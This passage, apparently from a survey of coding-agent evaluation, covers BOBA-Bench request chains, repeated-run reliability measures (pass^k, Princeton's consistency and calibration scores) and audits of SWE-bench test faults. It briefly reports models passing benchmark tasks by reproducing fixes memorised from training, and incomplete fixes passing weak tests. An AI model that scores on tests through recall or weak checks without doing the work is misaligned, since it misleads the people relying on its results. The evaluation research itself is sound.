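
Chains with several failures probably contain harder requests, which alone would cause some of this decline. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on that code than on code containing an unnoticed mistake. So the mistakes made later work harder, but the requests in those chains were also harder.

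For nine of the ten models, the most common failure was breaking something unrelated to the request. In 23% to 43% of attempts, the agent broke a test that had been passing, usually one from its own earlier work. Agents also left out parts of a request, got the logic wrong, or wrote new code that the program never reached. They normally wrote and ran their own tests before submitting, but this barely reduced the chance of a mistake. An agent that has misunderstood a request can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding.

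### Reviewing the code and reporting a failure

A second agent could review each change before the next request, but only if it could recognise faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished changes, half of them wrong. Each wrong change had a correct counterpart written by the same model for the same request. The models judged 53% of the changes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The four Claude models and three others were too lenient, accepting between 77% and 95% of the wrong changes. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

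This was a severe test because an agent had already checked and submitted each of the wrong changes, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone. A reviewer might do better on a random sample of agents' mistakes, but the ones a reviewer needs to catch are those that survive an agent's own checks.

The researchers also tested how much agents gained from being told about a mistake. After each failed request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. An agent could get up to 20 of these chances in a chain, so the rise is not the effect of one correction, as it is sometimes described. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the models, and for three of them it could have been due to chance.

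The message raises r, the share of errors the agent fixes. With it, agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the benefit came from the information rather than another attempt. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened.

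The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points, and they required 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain. In a separate experiment with two models, telling agents once which tests had failed achieved about as much as three rounds of telling them only that something was wrong. Individual false alarms did little harm. When the researchers told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it working.

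Incomplete requests may have caused some failures in BOBA-Bench. An agent can do everything a request asks and still fail if the hidden tests require something the request omits. Two models attempted the requests without seeing the tests and together solved 78% of them. Language models, including one of those two, then checked the rest for omissions. Some of these requests stayed in the benchmark as hard but fair, and models rewrote others. No person had reviewed the requests when the paper appeared, so some of the chains that every model failed could contain unfair requests. The projects are also all in Python, many are small, and some of the 20 requests in a chain have little to do with each other.

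### Messy code or undetected breakage

Programmers have long worried that hurried, untidy code makes later changes harder, a problem they call technical debt. Coding agents might build up this debt as well as make outright mistakes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that they do. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints at which the requirements grow and the agent has to extend its own program. None of the 15 agents tested solved a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source projects and twice as eroded, which means roughly that more of its complexity was concentrated in a few complicated functions. Human projects deteriorated less often over time, and by less.

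These results show that agents write untidy code, but not that the untidiness caused the failures. Since even the best agent failed most checkpoints, most of the later work must have started from programs that were already wrong. To separate the effects of untidiness from those of earlier errors, researchers need to compare working agent code with working human code.

In BOBA-Bench, agents attempted the same requests on code written by the developers and on code they had written themselves. The code had passed all its tests in both cases. Across eleven models, the average success rate was only one percentage point lower on the agents' own code.

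*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The study covered five coding systems, each with two models, and produced 1,996 pairs of results.

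Agents did worse on their own code in all ten combinations, with a success rate on later tasks that was 5.6 percentage points lower on average. When they also had to keep the tests for earlier changes passing, they succeeded 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own. On the first change, where both versions started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

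In one sequence of tasks, Claude Code changed how a program split its input into lines, and got it wrong. It reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed that too. The same agent with the same model had solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed the earlier tests. In two-thirds of cases it did not, and only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when agents did the same tasks from the developers' code. When the agent's code did pass the earlier tests, agents did 2.3 points better on it than on the developers' code, a difference that could be chance. Neither the size of an agent's earlier change nor the number of other parts of the program that depended on it predicted trouble with the next task.

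SWE-Maintain's agents were much less successful than BOBA-Bench's, even on the developers' code. One likely reason is that its instructions have a median length of 24 words, while BOBA-Bench's requests average about 600. Both studies still point to undetected breakage as the main cause, at least over the lengths they tested, and their agreement is more convincing because of this difference. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on longer stretches of project history and also found that they had particular trouble keeping existing features working.

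Messy code may still matter in a real project, which may accumulate thousands of changes. SWE-Maintain follows at most two earlier changes and BOBA-Bench at most 19. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a similar design with only one earlier piece of work, which an agent and a person implement in equivalent ways before an agent attempts a follow-on task. None of these designs can detect problems that take years to appear.

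They also all measure how well an agent copes with the code. An agent can read a long, repetitive file in seconds, but a person may struggle to understand it. The agents finished the Fermat proof despite its duplicated theorems, but the mathematicians who maintain Lean's library would not accept the code.

Evidence from software in use is limited but mildly reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, within 90 days, projects reversed 10.5% of the changes they had accepted from Claude Code and 11.5% of those from people. The difference could easily be chance, and the figures exclude changes that the projects rejected. About 9.5% of Claude Code's changes contained a pattern associated with security flaws, roughly twice the human rate, and a project might not discover such a flaw within 90 days.

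The average difference in BOBA-Bench is small, but it was larger for some models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did 3 to 4 points worse on their own working code than on the developers', more than chance would readily explain. That is a minor handicap on one request, but a project that makes hundreds of requests would face it each time.

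## Measuring consistency, robustness and self-knowledge

Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every night needs it to succeed every time, and an average success rate does not show how likely that is. Researchers therefore run each task several times and look at how the results vary. Some also reword the request, make the tools fail, or ask the agent how confident it is in its work.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

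Two measures describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks.

The two imaginary agents from the opening section both succeed 80% of the time. The steady agent always completes the same 80% of tasks, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any given task.

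| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The gap widens with more runs. Over 20 runs, the steady agent's pass^k is still 80%, while the erratic agent's falls to about 1%. Calculating pass^k for each task before averaging is important, because raising the overall 80% to the fifth power would give 33% for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one.

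OpenAI's researchers used pass@k in 2021 to score the original Codex model. It suits a developer who can easily recognise a good result, because making several attempts then takes little more effort than making one. Pass^k, which suits work that nobody checks, comes from τ-bench. In this 2024 benchmark, an agent acts as a customer service representative for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the company's rules. The grader compares the final database with the correct one.

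Consistency is important in customer service because many people make the same request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request only three times out of five, which could anger customers and bring legal trouble. Developers rarely need the same bug fixed repeatedly, but they might have an agent update a project's libraries every week. A successful trial run is good evidence about later runs only if the agent's results are consistent.

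### Repeated runs of coding agents

Coding agents often fail to repeat their successes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests them on work other than fixing reported bugs, gave each agent three attempts at every task. Agents solved two to three times as many tasks at least once (pass@3) as they solved on all three attempts (pass^3).

A model's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual cases vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. Its overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But it passed only 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. It therefore passed 97% of the cases at least once (pass@5) but 47% every time (pass^5). The paper describes the unstable cases as a small set, although they were half of the total.

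The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so stronger models may do better on the same cases. METR's agents were much more consistent, but METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty, and an agent will be consistent on tasks far below or far above its ability.

Even at temperature zero, an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of runs at temperature zero that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have had identical results, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) succeeded in one set and failed in the other. On one project, the agent solved 30% of the tasks in one set of runs and none in the other. With a second model, the outcome differed on 12.7% of tasks.

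Some of this variation comes from the rounding differences on busy servers described earlier. An agent can turn a tiny difference into a large one because its early choices determine what it reads next. In the login example, one run might search for "empty password" and find the test, while another searches for "login" and opens a different file. Runs can also differ because a website changes or a tool times out. Users can't set the temperature for many reasoning models.

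In 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran six combinations of model and harness on all 500 tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that runs of the same task diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

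A two-point improvement that a company announces after a single run may therefore be due entirely to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a real two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point gain about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

Models also differ in how much their scores vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and extend web applications, repeated its full test three times for several models. Claude Fable 5's score had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.001 apart in the main results, which is too close to tell which was better. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

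### What the Princeton researchers measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure more than success on repeated runs. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems where failures can kill people, and found four recurring concerns: consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failures, and safety, by which they mean how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

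The final version of their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each also attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires steps such as searching the web, reading files and running code. People answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly.

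The agents attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also tested them with five rewordings of each task, with changes to the format of data and tools, and with faults injected into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

These are some of the latest GAIA scores. The scores for Google's models come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and those for GPT-5.5 come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Every measure except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

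| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

### Consistency

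Outcome consistency measures how far an agent's runs agree. If a share p of the runs at a task succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 on GAIA implies that its five runs all agreed on between 38% and 58% of the questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.84, the range is 75% to 83%.

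The formula gives a perfect score of 1 to an agent that always fails. This problem also arises in practice. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which asks coding agents to improve qualities of software other than its features, one agent scored exactly 0.0 in all five runs. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the early-2024 model completed only 20.5% of the tasks on τ-bench but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, well above GPT-5.5's score on GAIA.

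An agent whose successes are pure chance does not score 0 either. Suppose each run is a coin flip. Of the 32 equally likely results of five flips, two are unanimous, ten split four to one and 20 split three to two. The average score is

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2.

With ten runs the average would be 0.1, so scores based on different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. The erratic agent from the first example, which has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, would average 0.49 over five runs.

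Some older published figures also use a different formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original version gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. The researchers corrected the mistake after readers noticed it. They also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the questions and answers.

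Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low and has improved little. The Google models in the table are a partial exception, since the newer ones are clearly more consistent than the older ones. GPT-5.5 is less consistent than any of them, though it is more accurate than both Gemini 2.5 models. Across the study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more in which one they use.

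The formula for outcome consistency may explain part of the slow improvement. It treats success and failure symmetrically, so an agent whose chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 80% keeps the same outcome consistency, even though its pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 33%. Pass^k is more useful than outcome consistency for a developer deciding what to leave unattended.

Consistency also covers how an agent carries out a task. The researchers found that agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each successful run, but in a different order. A coding agent might always edit a form, add a server check and write a test, but begin with a different one each time. Computing use and cost also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA's harder questions, which makes budgeting difficult.

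### Robustness

Each robustness score is a simple ratio,

accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy,

with a maximum of 1. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, it scores 0.85.

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format. In a typical format change, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". These changes are realistic but mild. Real services also change in ways the study didn't test, such as reorganising a whole database.

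The fault test may have been milder than it sounds. In the pseudocode the researchers published, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times itself, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fault would then reach the agent in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

of calls. If the experiments worked this way, the high scores say little about how agents handle frequent failures.

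Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, missing capitals and typos. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy. Newer models did better but still lost some accuracy. The losses were mostly smaller on τ-bench, probably because an airline agent can take only a few actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question may search for the wrong thing.

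For coding agents, this suggests that two developers could ask for the same change and get different results because one of them typed carelessly. The Princeton scores don't measure how often that happens, since neither benchmark involves changing a codebase. The rewritten questions also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewrite names France and Paris, so the agent doesn't have to identify them.

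The ratio also misses changes that cancel out, because it compares averages. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the agent would still score 1, even though a developer who had learned to trust it with the first ten would see them fail.

### Knowing when it has failed

An agent that could recognise its own failures would be much easier to leave unsupervised, because a person could check only the doubtful work. This involves two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

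To calculate calibration, the researchers group the tasks by stated confidence. They take the difference between average confidence and the success rate in each group, average these differences weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. For discrimination, Princeton's *Methodology* page describes comparing every success with every failure. The score is the share of pairs in which the success received the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

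A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two. If c is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

1 − average of (c − y)².

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their tasks. The first always reports 80% confidence, while the second reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed.

| | Always claims 80% | Claims 95% or 30% |
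|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which results to check. The second is less well calibrated, but a person who checked every result with confidence below 50% would find all of its failures.

Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved reliably. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash's discrimination was 0.52, barely better than guessing. One possible reason is that better models make fewer of the mistakes that are easy to notice, so the failures that remain are the ones they can't tell from successes.

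Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, but it can mislead when models differ in accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have scored 0.79 on GAIA this way, and it actually scored 0.80. If it had always claimed 79%, it would have scored about 0.84. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.80 but was much less accurate, and always claiming 63% would have given it only 0.77. The two models have the same predictability score, but only GPT-5.5's confidence would help much in choosing which answers to check.

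On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better than chance. Many models were also badly overconfident on those tasks. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, which would lead people to check work that was fine.

The agents gave these ratings after finishing, so good ratings would save a developer time reviewing the results but would not help in deciding which jobs to give the agents. The researchers asked for ratings because ordinary users can't see the probabilities inside most commercial models. Software with access to them might predict failures better.

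### What the overall score means

The Princeton team averages consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score. The consistency part gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and use of resources. On the current tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The team concludes that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which capability improved greatly.

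The high starting reliability score complicates the comparison. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 for reliability on τ-bench while failing four out of five tasks, because it failed consistently and rewording barely reduced its already low accuracy. An improvement from 0.70 to 0.87 closes more than half the gap to a perfect score, so it is not obviously small.

Some results support the researchers' conclusion. On GAIA, they found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Reliability improved more on τ-bench, where Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives that model 60.3% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.81, and its *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 79.5% and 0.89. But predictability rose by 0.15 and consistency by only 0.04, and a more accurate agent can score higher on predictability without getting better at identifying its own failures.

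The separate scores are therefore more informative than the overall one, and are best read alongside accuracy. The newest models on the tracker date from April and May 2026, so it doesn't yet cover models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Would a good enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that these measurements are still needed because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept the logic of the objection that the measurements will soon be unnecessary, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent.

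An agent with 80% average success can have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%, so the average is a poor guide to consistency. At 98% average success, the range is only 90% to 98%. Consistency therefore follows from accuracy only when accuracy is very high, and the required accuracy rises with the number of times the agent has to succeed.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested models that were already close to that point. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

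The best five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 85.8% by this standard, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model could answer at least one question in every family.

To estimate pass^4 from six answers, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be correct. If c answers are correct, this is

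C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If five of the six are correct, the result is 5/15, or a third. The score for a family is the product of its four questions' scores. One wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore reduces its score from 100% to 33%.

This measure is strict, so 85.8% is better than it first appears. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few families, which made them closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one.

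The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a panel had got it wrong, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy ones. Several models on that panel were older than those in the final test. The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Four people each answered the original question in every family, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, which is below the best models' score on a single try. All four were right on 63% of the questions. The researchers didn't measure how consistently each person answered the same questions when asked again.

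Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the exact figures have little bearing on coding agents, which work mostly with text. The result still weakens the objection. Even when average accuracy is 97%, how often a model will be right 16 times in a row can vary widely. The same applies to a coding agent that handles 16 small requests a day, and its tasks are much harder than counting mugs, as the chains of requests in BOBA-Bench showed.

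### When variation is useful

Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone who asks for ten product names wants ten different ones. In programming, variation is useful whenever there is a reliable way to choose among attempts, and training on checkable tasks depends on that variation.

Rabanser and colleagues answer that people can leave out any measure that does not suit their purpose. This works well for the order of an agent's actions. A bank that has to audit every change might insist on the same order every time, while most developers would not care whether the agent wrote the test or the fix first. An agent that can try another route may also cope better when the usual one is blocked.

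It works less well for outcomes. When nobody is going to choose between attempts, a developer wants every run to succeed, and variation in the result means that some runs fail. A developer doesn't want an agent to fail consistently either, although predictable failures are easier to plan around. High outcome consistency is useful together with high accuracy, and pass^k measures that combination directly.

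### From benchmark scores to a reliability claim

The Princeton study used one harness for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results. It used only 26 tasks from τ-bench, so each task is worth almost four percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in products that use a higher setting. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and Codex, which would fill the largest gap for software developers. For now, repeated runs give reasonable evidence about how consistent coding agents are, but there is much less evidence about how rewording affects them or whether they can recognise their own failures.

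Engineers in other fields define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which none of these scores provides. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate this probability for agents. People haven't agreed on whether it is a failure when an agent gets the right result in an unsafe way, and nobody can list everything users will ask for.

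Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that the engineering approach can still work if a claim of reliability defines failure, states the conditions it covers, and is backed by evidence from the exact system in use. Unlike most benchmarks, they count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when an agent notices it lacks the evidence and asks a person. On GAIA, that agent would get no credit for asking.

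They also treat the evidence as temporary, because a change to the model, the instructions or a tool can alter how an agent behaves. The affected parts then need testing again. A team that measures its coding agent's consistency in June and switches to a new model in July can't assume the June figures still apply, even if the new model has a higher average score.

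## When passing the tests does not mean the work is right

Success rates, time horizons and pass^k are only as accurate as the grader that decides whether each run succeeded. For coding agents, the grader is usually a set of tests. Tests can reject correct code and accept faulty code, and an agent can pass them without doing what the user wanted.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small fault in its login code, which queried the database even when a request contained no username. Someone reported this, and the project accepted a two-line fix that makes the code return immediately if the username or password is missing.

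In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned repairs like this into a benchmark. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the changed tests before and after each fix, and dropped the task if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

In the Django task, an agent receives the report and the whole project as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. To solve the task, its change has to pass every fail-to-pass test, which the old code fails, and every regression test, which the old code already passed. A fail-to-pass test here could check that a login without a username causes no database query. The median task has 51 regression tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks whether the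 agent has fixed the reported problem.

The tasks were hard for the models of the time. A project has 438,000 lines of code on average, and the real fix changes about 33 of them. The best model in the first results, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Developers write tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them. OpenAI tried to remove such cases from SWE-bench by having software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and discard those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting 500 tasks, which soon became the standard measure of coding ability.

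By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

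The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the request, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests can start.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in a single pull request. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the problem they had been given and still failed.

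The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, though it is sometimes quoted as if it covered the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which were the most likely to have unfair tests. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. A model that failed these 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, so a leader at 80.9% was only 2.7 points below the highest score it could reach honestly.

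### Answers seen in training

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and companies train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the fix before it attempts the task. This problem is known as contamination. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones, and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing newer versions of a project. The exception was GPT-4, which solved 1.96% of the older issues they tried and none of the newer ones. But the models solved so few issues that the comparison had little chance of detecting contamination.

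OpenAI's later evidence is much stronger. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about what they could recall of each task, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. Given part of a sentence from the Django report, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines of the real fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another project word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix when given little more than the task's identifier.

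Contamination can also help a model pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. A capable model that works only from the description would fail a test like this.

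OpenAI does not say how many points contamination adds to a score. OpenAI also had some interest in retiring the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But the audit found contamination in OpenAI's own model too, and anyone can check the examples of faulty tests, which are public. The research group Epoch AI, which still runs the benchmark, now marks it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

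### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI advised other companies to instead report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the benchmark in the same way.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, since nobody looked closely at the tasks the filter passed.

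Besides strict tests and vague descriptions, this audit found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from weak tests, and others from models that guessed or remembered a detail the description left out.

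No single benchmark has become the new standard. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, because the tests in a pull request were not designed to judge other solutions. Researchers have also published many benchmarks of larger or less tidy work. For example, *WideSWE* (2026) has 120 tasks that each require coordinated changes to several projects, and the best of seven systems completed 42.5% of them. Faulty tests also cause problems in training, where companies use similar tests to reward models.

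### Code that passes but that maintainers would not accept

A change can pass fair tests and still be unwelcome. It might repeat code from elsewhere in the project, ignore the project's conventions, or fix the reported case but miss a similar one. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes covered 95 tasks from three projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

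They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and how variable the reviewers were. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, for instance, METR gives the model a score of 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. The maintainers objected mainly to poor style, breaking other code, and not solving the problem, so a rejected change was not necessarily wrong. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

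METR helped the models by removing leftover debugging files from their changes and telling the maintainers not to expect new tests. But the models also had a more important disadvantage, because each had only one attempt and couldn't revise and resubmit its change after review, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better instructions might resolve many of the objections. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, so the proportion may be quite different today.

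In a smaller comparison in 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks and found none of it ready to merge as it stood. Those tasks involved changes of over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, so the two results don't form a trend.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, to see whether the grader had been unfair. They found a valid change for only one task. This result and OpenAI's audit do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI searched the tasks where a strong model kept failing, while METR checked a small number of failed changes from three projects. A test can also be unfair and still reject a change that is wrong anyway.

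### Assignments that are larger than a patch

SWE-bench gives the agent a written description of one problem. At work, the description is often incomplete, and other people know the missing details. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each played by a language model. It includes 101 assignments, each in a different real project. The agent starts with a short handover note and has to work out the rest from colleagues, chat histories and documents, some of which contradict each other.

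KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) gives further details. The note is about 200 words long, the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, and the agent has eight hours. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. These were the results for the three best of the eleven models:

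| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Some difference between the two columns is inevitable. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would complete only about 6% of assignments. The researchers also gave two of the models all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed nearly 79% of the tests, which by the same calculation should have raised its completions to about 24%, but it still completed eight.

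So the extra information helped the agents do more of each assignment without getting any more of them finished. In the runs of Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers studied most closely, there was trouble at several stages:

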